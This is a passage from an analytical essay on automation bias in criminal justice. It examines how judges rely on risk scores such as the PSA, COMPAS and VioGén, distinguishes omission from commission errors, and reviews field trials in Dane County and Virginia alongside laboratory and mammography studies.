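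Evidence that such incentives matter comes from Kentucky. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. She could therefore compare defendants with identical risk scores. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, so it had an effect beyond the prediction itself. (An earlier version of her analysis put the increase at 50%.)

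Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shields judges from some of the blame for a mistake. Her results fit that explanation, but judges who used the recommendation as a shortcut would also have become more lenient. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether judges had formed their own view of a case before following the recommendation. Judges may also have shown selective adherence, since Albright found that they departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

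In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether following an algorithm protects a judge from blame by the American public. Respondents read about a judge who granted probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. The versions differed in whether the judge had decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and in whether the advice had favoured probation or prison. Respondents then rated how much they blamed the judge.

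The first study combined two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, a judge who had followed the algorithm received more blame, by 9% of the scale, and one who had gone against it received more by 6% of the scale. Following the algorithm therefore gave the judge no cover in this study. Both effects were small, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In a second study with 1,423 people, neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the algorithm changed the blame significantly.

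Respondents disagreed somewhat in ways the averages did not show. When the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. Some evidence also suggested that respondents blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm because they thought judges should use their own judgment, though Ozer and colleagues caution that this part of the analysis is not very robust.

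These experiments undermine the claim that the public forgives a judge who followed the score, but they do not show that judges know this. A judge who expects the score to protect her has the same incentive to follow it whether or not she is right, and she may be worried about a newspaper or an election opponent rather than the general public. Ozer and colleagues also tested only wrongful release, not needless detention.

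### Moray's argument that checking rarely can be rational

In the remaining case, a judge follows a wrong score because she did not check it. Jovchevski and colleagues associate this weak form of automation bias with negligence. The psychologist Neville Moray thought that people often made judgments of this kind too quickly. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's article *Complacency*, objected that people who call an operator "complacent" blame the operator for what may be the fault of poor system design.

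His argument runs as follows:

1. Attention is scarce, so checking one thing means not checking another.
2. A sensible person gives each thing as much attention as its chance of failure and the harm of a failure warrant.
3. A reliable aid rarely fails.
4. A sensible person will therefore check a reliable aid only rarely, unless a failure would do great harm.
5. Anyone who checks only rarely will miss some failures.

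Failing to notice an aid's error therefore does not prove bias. To show bias, a critic needs a standard for how often the person should have checked the aid and evidence that she checked less often than that.

A judge might have 40 bail reports and two hours to prepare. Comparing one report with the full criminal record takes ten minutes, so checking them all would take nearly seven hours. She has to choose which ones to check, and she may miss some errors even if she chooses well.

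The argument does not excuse every laboratory error. In Manzey's first experiment, eleven students opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. They had already made the effort to check, so a sensible division of attention does not explain their error.

### A rule for when to check

A simple rule supplies the missing standard. Let *p* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* the chance that checking reveals the error, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *c* the cost of checking, in the same units as *L*. Checking pays when

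*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the expected benefit of checking, since a check prevents the loss only if the aid is wrong and the check reveals the error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a fuller model in which a worker who finds an error must also redo the task. The simple rule can account for this by subtracting the effort of redoing the task from *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* = 0.8, *L* = 500 and *c* = 0.5. If the aid is wrong in 2% of cases, the expected benefit of checking is 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8, which is sixteen times *c*. If the aid is wrong once in 2,000 cases (*p* = 0.0005), the expected benefit is 0.2, which is less than *c*. The break-even point is *p* = *c*/(*dL*) = 0.00125, or one error in 800 cases. By this rule, a judge who handled 2,000 cases with the more reliable aid would be right never to check, even though she would let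 through about one error on average.

AI research tools are far from that threshold. The range of hallucination rates that Ho and Martin cite starts at 17%, though current products may do better. At 17%, the same invented *d* and *L* give checking a benefit of 68, so it would be worthwhile even if it took a hundred times as much effort as in the example.

The quality of the check matters as much as the error rate. With the aid that is wrong in 2% of cases, a glance that reveals only one error in twenty (*d* = 0.05) has an expected benefit of 0.5, equal to its cost. Checking whether a cited case exists reveals almost every error (*d* close to 1), but no check can reveal an error in a forecast based on correct records until the court date (*d* = 0). *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI provides.

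Checking can also take a lot of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, points out that in work that depends heavily on judgment, checking an answer can take nearly as much effort as deciding the question. To verify that a precedent cited by a tool covers her case, a judge has to read the precedent and compare the facts, which is most of what she would have done without the tool. The stakes may well justify that effort, but then the tool has saved her little time.

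People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical work on how much time AI saves, cites experimental evidence of this from 2023.

Fok also distinguishes between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by the strategy behind it. The judge with the very reliable aid fails on outcome in the one case where the aid was wrong, but her strategy was sound. Most laboratory studies of automation bias grade outcomes, because they count how many wrong answers participants accept. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assesses strategy by comparing participants with a simulated rational decision-maker who sides with the AI in the same share of disagreements. Since both side with the AI equally often, if the simulated decision-maker scores higher, the participants are siding with it in the wrong cases.

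### Unknown error rates and other people's losses

The rule has two weaknesses as a defence of judges. First, a judge rarely knows *p*. Vendors seldom publish error rates for her exact question, and an average can mislead her, because a tool that handles federal procedure well may be poor on Tennessee's open meetings law. Her own experience helps little when nobody corrects the errors, as with needless detention. Second, the rule ignores that checking is her best way to find out how often the aid is wrong, so a judge who follows it will check too little.

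Underestimating an AI tool's error rate is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. *Counting the Bandages* shows that when a worker underestimates the rate by a factor *m*, the loss grows with *m* − 1 − ln *m*. In the paper's illustrative case, a worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall after counting the extra errors. By the same formula, a worker who thinks the rate is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes. A judge who is unsure of the error rate should therefore check more than her best guess suggests. She may not feel the need to, since she notices the minutes she saves and may never learn of the errors.

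The other weakness is that the judge does not bear most of the loss. If a wrong score keeps a man in jail for a month, he may lose his job and his home, while the judge loses nothing unless someone discovers the mistake. Suppose his loss is 500 and hers, from embarrassment or a reversal on appeal, is only 10. With the aid that is wrong in 2% of cases, checking is worth 8 if we count his loss and 0.16 if we count only hers. If the burden of checking is 0.5, a judge who considered only her own interests would be correct to skip it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* treats the worker's interests and the institution's separately for this reason.

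A court asking whether a judge checked enough therefore has to use the defendant's loss for *L*. The judge's legal duty to decide for herself supports this, since the duty does not depend on whether checking is worth the effort to her.

Sometimes a judge's workload makes adequate checking impossible. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. If a court schedules bail hearings two minutes apart and a judge misses a false entry in a report, the responsibility lies mainly with whoever set the schedule. The defendant is in jail either way, but a court that attributed the error to the judge's bias might send her for training and leave the schedule unchanged.

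## Omission and commission errors with a risk score

The report on the 22-year-old arrested for theft can lead a judge into either error. Suppose the missed court date on it belongs to another man with the same name, and raises the defendant's failure-to-appear total from 2 to 4. The court's docket shows that the defendant came to every hearing, but the judge does not check it and detains him because of the score. This is a commission error, because she acted on a false entry that the docket contradicted.

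The next man has low scores and no warning flag for violence. According to the police report, he told his former girlfriend that he would kill her if she testified. The judge stops reading after seeing the scores and releases him without ordering him to stay away from the woman. This is an omission error, because the judge missed the threat when the risk report did not flag it.

The PSA could not have flagged the threat, because threats are not among its nine factors. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) excludes threats and harassment from violent offences, so even a criminal charge of making threats would not count as one. In Montana, according to the notes in Missoula County's *PSA/Pretrial Expert Working Group* (2019), the score was also "not helpful" in domestic assault cases, and courts could use a separate domestic-violence instrument alongside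 it.

A sentencing judge can make the same errors with COMPAS. She makes a commission error if she gives a man a longer sentence because a wrong answer about drug use raised his score, even though a medical report in the file shows he is not using drugs. She makes an omission error if she overlooks evidence that his older brother forced him to take part in the crime, because the score doesn't reflect it.

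### What enters the score and what does not

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a notation that helps to locate these errors. *Y* is the outcome the instrument predicts, such as a missed court date. *X* stands for the recorded facts that go into the instrument, and *U* for case-specific facts that the judge may know but the instrument does not receive. Noise, such as the judge's own fatigue, is *ε*. The instrument's prediction and the judge's are then

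*Ŷ*ₘ = *f*(*X*) and *Ŷ*ₕ = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*).

For the PSA, *f* is the points table. The judge's *g* is the way she combines what she knows. Nobody can write it down, and it may change from one case to the next. A judge with automation bias uses *f*(*X*) in place of *g*, so her decision no longer depends on *U*.

The death threat is part of *U*. The other man's court date is a false entry in *X*, so the score will be wrong even if the formula works perfectly.

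Some of the information outside a risk score is noise, so ignoring it is not always a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put remorse in *U* and demeanour in *ε*, but the two can be hard to tell apart in a courtroom. They also describe a study in which the judges who did worse than an algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though the address predicted little. A judge who disregards such an address because of a low score therefore loses little useful information.

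A judge therefore makes an omission error only if the missed fact matters to the decision. At sentencing, a fact can matter without predicting *Y*. The brother's coercion makes the man less blameworthy whether or not he will offend again.

### Classifying a decision fact by fact

In Skitka's flight task, the two errors were easy to tell apart because the aid either gave a directive or showed nothing. But a risk report always contains a number, and a bail judge always has to make a decision. If she releases a man with a low score and overlooks a danger, this could be called a commission error, because she acted on a wrong score, or an omission error, because she missed something the aid did not raise.

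To avoid this ambiguity, we can take each relevant fact separately and ask what the aid did with it.

| What the aid did with the fact | What the judge did | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out | Overlooked it, or gave it too little weight because of the score | Omission error |
| Covered it and got it wrong | Relied on the result although available evidence contradicted it | Commission error |
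| Covered it correctly | Relied on the result | No error about this fact |

One decision can contain both errors. In July 2017, a San Francisco judge released Lamonte Mims after seeing his PSA scores. According to ABC7 News, the form recorded no previous jail sentence, although Mims had served three months, and the judge assumed that the assessment was accurate. Five days later, Mims and Fantasy Decuir killed Edward French. *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life* (San Francisco District Attorney) reports that both received life terms for the murder. *Letter offers window into mistaken release* (Lee, 2017) describes a letter in which the pretrial service admitted the scoring error and told the court that a correct score would have kept Mims in custody.

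The PSA covers previous jail sentences, so relying on the false "no" could be a commission error. KPBS (2017) reports that Mims was also on felony probation and that police had just arrested him for gun possession. The PSA has no factor for probation or guns, so giving too little weight to either because of the score would be an omission error. But the news reports do not establish that the judge made either error. She may have had no document that contradicted the "no", in which case her mistake did not involve automation bias. She may also have considered the gun and decided that supervision was enough.

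Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack a woman again. Its 35 questions cover the abuse and its intensity, the man's access to weapons and his mental health, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a 2016 case in which VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye, and the judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later.

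VioGén includes questions about violence, so it covered the danger but apparently misjudged it. If the judge relied on the score despite the injury in front of her, she made a commission error. If the instrument had no questions about violence at home, overlooking the same injury would be an omission error.

Accounts of the case differ on who refused to protect her. The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020) reports that police concluded she faced little risk and does not mention the judge. The court ordered the interior ministry to pay her family €180,000. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, attributes the state's liability to a miscalculated risk.

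A score can also omit the outcome the judge needs to know about. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her former partner from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because police had rated the risk as low, and seven months later the father killed both girls. The rating may have covered only the risk of further attacks on the mother, not the risk to the children.

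### False positives and false negatives are different errors

With some tools, commission errors correspond to false positives and omission errors to false negatives. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses one such type, alerting tools, which either warn the user or show nothing. A user makes a commission error by obeying a false warning, and an omission error by doing nothing because no warning appeared.

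When a judge uses a risk score, an omission error does not always lead to a false negative, because the facts the score leaves out can favour either side. Suppose a man with a high score broke both legs after his arrest and cannot walk. Because the score looks decisive, the judge overlooks the medical report and detains him as likely to flee. She has made an omission error, but the result is probably a false positive.

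The two pairs also differ in that false positives and false negatives are predictions that turn out to be wrong, while omission and commission errors are decisions that were wrong on the evidence available when the judge made them. Suppose a judge reads all the evidence, concludes that a high score is correct, and detains a man who would not have been arrested again. That is a false positive but not a commission error. If she detains the 22-year-old because of another man's missed court date, she has made a commission error even if the 22-year-old would have fled.

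A judge may also skip the file and make no error, if the score is accurate and the file contains nothing that would change her decision. This is still automation bias, because she let the score replace her own search. Counting wrong decisions would not detect it, but checking a record of which documents she opened might.

For the same reason, a new offence after release does not prove that the judge made an error. According to Spanish interior ministry figures reported by The New York Times, about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% with a low score said they had been harmed again. Some women will come to harm even if every score is accurate and every judge reads the whole file. To establish an error, we need to know what the file contained and whether the score led the judge to disregard it.

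That evidence is often missing. In early 2025, a court in Málaga refused a restraining order to a woman named Lina, whom VioGén had rated at medium risk. Three weeks later, she died in a fire that her former partner allegedly started. BBC reporters could not establish whether the score had affected the refusal. Another judge at the same court told them that the score was only one factor in her decisions. She said she sometimes grants orders to women with negligible scores and sometimes sees no danger where the score is high.

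Counts of deaths among women with low scores are also easy to misread as evidence against VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had negligible or low scores. If the scores contained no information, we would expect about 81, because 83% of women with active cases fall into those low-risk groups. The comparison is rough, since the killings and the active cases come from different periods. The ministry also points out that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others.

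### How film readers treated unmarked mammograms

Breast screening provides evidence that people take the absence of a warning as reassurance. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays that might otherwise be overlooked. The person reading the X-ray decides whether to recall the woman for tests.

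Twenty film readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 others examined the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately included many that the software missed. It put no mark on nine of the cancers and marked only the wrong places on eleven.

| Type of case | Correct decisions without the software | Correct decisions with the software |
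|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 46% | 21% |
| No cancer, wrongly marked | 87% | 92% |
| No cancer, unmarked | 88% | 94% |

The largest difference was for the unmarked cancers. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on the films, but the figure still falls from 54% to 33% when they are excluded. The readers with the software did better on healthy women whose films had no marks. Chance could explain the differences for correctly marked cancers and for wrongly marked healthy cases.

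The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random. They recruited the unaided group only after seeing how badly the aided group had done, so the groups may have differed in some way other than the use of the aid. Lower qualifications are unlikely to explain the aided group's poor results, since 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. A judge who sees a low score could likewise stop reading before the page with the threat, or read the threat and dismiss it as anger.

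Either habit can be sensible. All the aided readers had used the software in an earlier British trial. In each of that trial's sets of 60 cases, one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers and six to eleven were not. In the new set, nine of the unmarked cases were cancers and 18 were not, and the researchers did not tell the readers about the change. An unmarked film was therefore a much less reliable sign of health than the readers had learned to expect.

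The closest equivalent to an unmarked film on a PSA report is a missing flag for violence. Judges may not react to it as strongly as film readers do to an unmarked film, because a prosecutor at a bail hearing can point out the threat, and nobody does this for a film reader.

### Measuring the size of each error

The unaided readers missed 54% of the unmarked cancers, so the software cannot be responsible for all of the aided readers' misses. We can define the size of each error as the error rate with the aid minus the error rate without it, on the same cases:

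- omission effect = misses with the aid − misses without it, in cases where the aid left out a relevant fact
- commission effect = wrong decisions with the aid − wrong decisions without it, in cases where the aid got a fact wrong

For the unmarked cancers, the omission effect was 25 percentage points (79% − 54%). In Skitka's flight task it was about 38 points, and in Manzey's first experiment the commission effect was about 36 points.

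The same measure would work for bail if comparable judges decided the same cases with and without the score, and if researchers established which facts each report left out or got wrong. Comparing all decisions before and after a court adopts an instrument would mix cases that have these omissions or errors with cases in which the instrument was right.

As a hypothetical example, suppose judges decide 1,000 cases both with and without the report. The report does not warn of a real danger in 100 cases, gives a false warning in another 100, and is right in the remaining 800.

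| What the aid did | Cases | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no warning of a real danger | 100 | 10 missed dangers | 30 missed dangers | +20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 100 | 20 wrongful detentions | 35 wrongful detentions | +15 |
| Was right | 800 | 100 errors of either kind | 60 errors of either kind | −40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 125 | −5 |

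The omission effect is 20 points and the commission effect is 15 points, so automation bias is causing errors. The aid still reduces errors overall, because it prevents 40 and adds 35.

The figures also show how hard it is to blame the aid for a particular mistake. Judges miss 30 dangers with the aid and would have missed ten without it. If the aid never helps a judge notice a danger that it leaves out, it caused 20 of the 30 misses. Someone harmed after one of these misses could therefore show only a two-in-three chance that the aid caused it.

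A study that counted only total errors would find 130 without the aid and 125 with it, and would probably report no significant difference. Similarly, in the British mammography trial, the software had no significant effect on the average performance of 50 readers. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that readers had made different recall decisions about the same case with and without the software about 28% of the time. None of these changes were visible in the average, though some probably occurred only because experts are inconsistent when they see a case twice.

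The aid's advantage in the example is also easily lost. If it left out a real danger in 130 cases instead of 100, and was right in 770 instead of 800, the same error rates would give 41 added errors and about 38 prevented. The aid would break even at 120 such cases and do more harm than good above that. A court with poor records, or with many cases involving threats that the instrument does not count, could exceed that number without seeing any change in the score reports.

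Some people may be worse off even when total errors fall. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a medical aid can reduce the risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. In the bail example, defendants and the public benefit from the 40 errors prevented, but if most of the missed dangers are threats against a partner, much of the harm falls on women like the former girlfriend in the police report.

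## Do risk scores lead judges into error? The evidence

Legal writers worry that a judge who receives a risk score will stop looking for other information. Many laws and policies keep a person in charge of automated decisions so that someone can catch the system's mistakes. This safeguard fails if that person approves whatever the system recommends. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, warn that such a person can contribute almost nothing while providing a false sense of security.

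Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the evidence should ease these fears. They conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, that judges often override the scores, and that nothing suggests judges use them as a shortcut. But the field studies they review measured judges' decisions, not what they read beforehand, so the evidence about shortcuts is only indirect.

### The trial in Dane County

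The strongest field evidence comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers believe it was the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in real criminal cases. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival and calculated PSA scores for all of them. Judges at bail hearings received a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. Prosecutors did not know the next number, so they could not steer cases into either group.

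In both groups, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of each arrest, and the lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family or record. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return to court.

The two published analyses cover 1,891 people from the trial's first year. The printout made almost no difference to how many received a signature bond. Without the printout, 705 of 943 people received one, and with it, 705 of 948 did.

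In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) asked whether the printout made the judge's decisions more accurate. They counted a signature bond as an error if the person then missed court or committed a crime, and cash bail as an error if the person would have done neither on a signature bond. As with needless detention, no one can observe the second kind of error directly.

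Randomisation solves part of this problem. Some share of defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and because the case numbers were effectively random, that share should be the same in both groups. The judge either gives these people a signature bond, which is correct, or imposes needless cash bail. The two outcomes add up to the same total in each group, so if correct signature bonds are one percentage point higher in one group, needless cash bail must be one point lower. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors without knowing how many errors the judge made in either group.

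Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes show how this works:

| Decision and outcome | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 |

Mistaken signature bonds fell by 1.1 points. Correct ones rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail must have fallen by the same amount. Together, these errors fell by about 1.8 points, but the margin of error on this simple calculation is about seven points either way. The same calculation gives small increases in errors for missed court dates and violent crimes, also well within the margin. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data, adjusted for defendants' characteristics, and found no significant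 change for any of the three outcomes.

These results are provisional. The two papers give different rates of missed court dates, 29.4% and 18%, for the same number of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues also present their results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final analysis. The research team has since completed a final report, which *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises for the county.

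### Agreement with advice the judge never saw

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA's recommendations in this trial followed them 70% of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts show something different:

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and ordered | 510 | 543 |
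| Signature bond recommended, cash bail ordered | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended and ordered | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond ordered | 195 | 162 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with 70% of the PSA's recommendations without seeing them. The PSA and the judge's decision are both based on a defendant's record, so their conclusions often match. The effect of the printout on agreement is the difference between the two columns, 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

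An override rate has the same weakness, because a judge can override many recommendations and still be influenced by them. The judge's decisions differed from 24.5% of the recommendations in the group with the printout and from 30.1% in the other group, where the judge did not see them, so seeing the recommendation made the judge disagree with it less often.

A very high agreement rate can make a program seem more influential than it is. Agudo and colleagues cite a figure from Catalonia, where officials disagree with RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be rubber-stamping its classifications. But if nine in ten prisoners were plainly low risk, officials and the program would agree about most of them even if the officials never saw its estimates. To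 measure the program's influence, we would need to know how the officials classify the same prisoners without it.

The Dane County counts also show how an average effect of zero can hide changes in a judge's decisions. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. With the printout, the judge was stricter with the first group and more lenient with the second, and these differences cancelled out in the total number of signature bonds.

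Imai and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence of a similar pattern by sex. Women received signature bonds in 79% of cases without the printout and 84% with it, while the rate for men fell from 74% to 72%.

### What an unchanged error rate can hide

The printout could have caused new errors in Dane County even though the overall error rate did not change significantly. If, for example, it had moved 5.6 of every 100 decisions towards the recommendation, correcting 3.5 errors and creating 2.1, the error rate would have fallen by 1.4 points, a change the trial was too small to detect. About 20 of the 948 people in the group with the printout would still have received a wrong decision because of it.

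Ben-Michael and colleagues came close to testing this when they separated the cases by recommendation. Some people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, so the recommendation was wrong for them. If seeing the PSA led the judge to follow these wrong recommendations, correct signature bonds in this group should have been rarer when the judge saw it than when the judge did not. The results resembled those for all cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the judge does not necessarily override the PSA correctly.

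That is some evidence against a large commission effect, but the group contains only 679 cases. A recommendation also counts as wrong here if its prediction turned out to be false, which the judge may have had no way of knowing at the hearing.

The direction of the judge's shift is also a reason for caution. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that replacing the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations would have led to needless cash bail substantially more often. The judge therefore moved towards cash bail in just the cases where the tool tended to be too harsh.

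The printout's influence could have been larger than the results suggest, for two reasons. First, the same judge decided cases with and without it. If the judge learned from the printouts to give more weight to, say, missed court dates, the judge may have started doing so in the other cases too. Second, both papers analyse only the choice between a signature bond and cash bail, not conditions such as drug testing and stay-away orders, so they would miss an omission error like overlooking the threat to the former girlfriend.

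### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk instrument for sentencing that recommends alternatives to incarceration for people with low scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of the instrument by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), who found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence declined over time.

The decline is evidence against the idea that judges grow more complacent with each score that seems to work. Manzey and colleagues' model predicts this pattern for users who notice no failures, and it should have increased the instrument's influence. But other changes could also explain the decline, such as early enthusiasm wearing off or new judges arriving who had never been trained on the instrument. A smaller average influence also doesn't show whether judges were rejecting mistaken recommendations or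 sound ones.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on a larger study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. The AI recommendations increased low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug offences, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Defendants recommended for an alternative punishment also received jail terms nearly a month shorter on average. The scores clearly influenced judges in this study, but this does not show that the judges made errors, since many of these offenders may have been good candidates for probation.

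Ho also found that, among offenders for whom the instrument recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14% reoffended when the judge followed the recommendation, compared with 25.7% when the judge incarcerated them instead. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

The comparison does not establish this, because judges did not choose at random whom to incarcerate. A judge may have rejected the recommendation for a man with a low score because she had read about threats or a relapse that the score left out. Such men would have reoffended more often whether or not she jailed them. If so, the 25.7% suggests that judges were finding signs of risk that the score missed. Alternatively, people may have lost their jobs and homes because they were jailed, which made them more likely to reoffend. In that case, the overrides did harm. The two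 rates are consistent with either explanation or a mix of both.

Stevenson and Doleac's estimate points in the opposite direction from Ho's. They simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations, and found shorter sentences and less incarceration but slightly more reoffending. They assumed that the people judges had incarcerated would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had incarcerated the riskier people within each score, the increase in reoffending would have been larger than estimated.

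Both studies found a racial pattern in the overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than the recommendation, while Black defendants received longer sentences than it implied. Ho found that judges rejected recommendations for an alternative punishment more often when the defendant was Black. Compared with similar white offenders, Black offenders were 6% less likely to receive an alternative and served a month longer in jail on average. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, described earlier, found the same tendency.

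A high override rate is therefore a poor measure of careful judging, since some overrides may reflect the defendant's race rather than the evidence.

### Judges who override well and judges who override badly

Overriding a risk score improves decisions only if the judge knows something useful that the score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested this with 62 judges in a court system that assigned cases at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the judges made better decisions than they would have by following the algorithm's recommendations.

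To find out why, the researchers collected details from case reports that the algorithm did not use, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. Adding these details improved a statistical model's predictions of the decisions made by judges who beat the algorithm, but worsened its predictions for the other judges. The judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The other judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address.

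The pattern suggests that the better judges were reading the file and using what mattered in it, but with only 62 judges, the evidence is tentative. It still comes closer than an override rate to testing whether judges search the file, because it connects their departures from the algorithm to particular facts in the file. It does not measure what those judges would have done without a recommendation, so it cannot show whether the algorithm made any of them search less.

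How much searching a score can displace also depends on how much judges did before. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a rule that used only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. A judge who already decides mostly by the charge and the prosecutor's request does little searching that a score could displace. A score might then have no effect on her error rate, even if she follows it without thinking, because it replaces one shortcut with another.

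### How far the field studies answer the worry

The field evidence refutes the strongest version of the worry, that judges simply do what the score recommends. In Dane County, the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail after seeing them. If the printout only ever moved decisions towards the recommendation, it caused at most about six new errors per 100 bail decisions, even if every move was wrong.

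The Dane County results come from a single county, where a judge may have had more time, better information or a different attitude to the tool than judges elsewhere. Risk scores may have a larger effect in other courts, as Albright's results for marginal cases in Kentucky suggest.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are therefore right that no field study they review has detected over-reliance, but this does not show that judges don't over-rely. Judges could still rely on risk scores harmfully in some cases when the average effect is modest, and they can override scores carelessly. The scores' influence might also decline because judges distrust them, rather than because judges check them better. The evidence fits the paper's conclusion that researchers still know little about when overrides help or hurt better than its suggestion that these studies should calm fears of automation bias.

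### Experiments in which the advice was wrong

Laboratory studies can test for errors more directly, because experimenters decide when the advice is wrong. Agudo and colleagues recruited 150 people in Spain through an online platform and asked them to judge three criminal cases. Only 12 participants had any work or educational background in justice. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. They also saw a verdict from a supposed AI system, which rated the probability of guilt as "high" or "low". The verdict matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

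Half the participants saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first. Everyone could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

In the case the AI got wrong, 49 of the 74 people who judged before seeing its verdict were correct (66.2%), compared with 28 of the 76 who judged after seeing it (36.8%). Seeing the wrong verdict therefore increased errors by about 29 percentage points, a large commission effect.

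Yet only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7%) adopted the AI's verdict when they had the chance to confirm or change it, and Agudo and colleagues describe this as a low level of automation bias. The full set of answers at that step explains how both results can be true:

| Answer after seeing the wrong verdict | Saw the AI's verdict first | Judged the case first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the witness statements | 26 | 32 |
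| Agreed with the AI | 15 | 10 |
| Chose "medium" | 35 | 32 |
| Total | 76 | 74 |

Most of the people whom the AI misled chose "medium" rather than agreeing with it fully, although every witness statement pointed the same way. A study that counted only agreement with wrong advice would have missed this partial effect. In court, a false high score might likewise lead a judge to set moderate bail for a man she would otherwise have released without conditions, and no one would record that she had followed the score.

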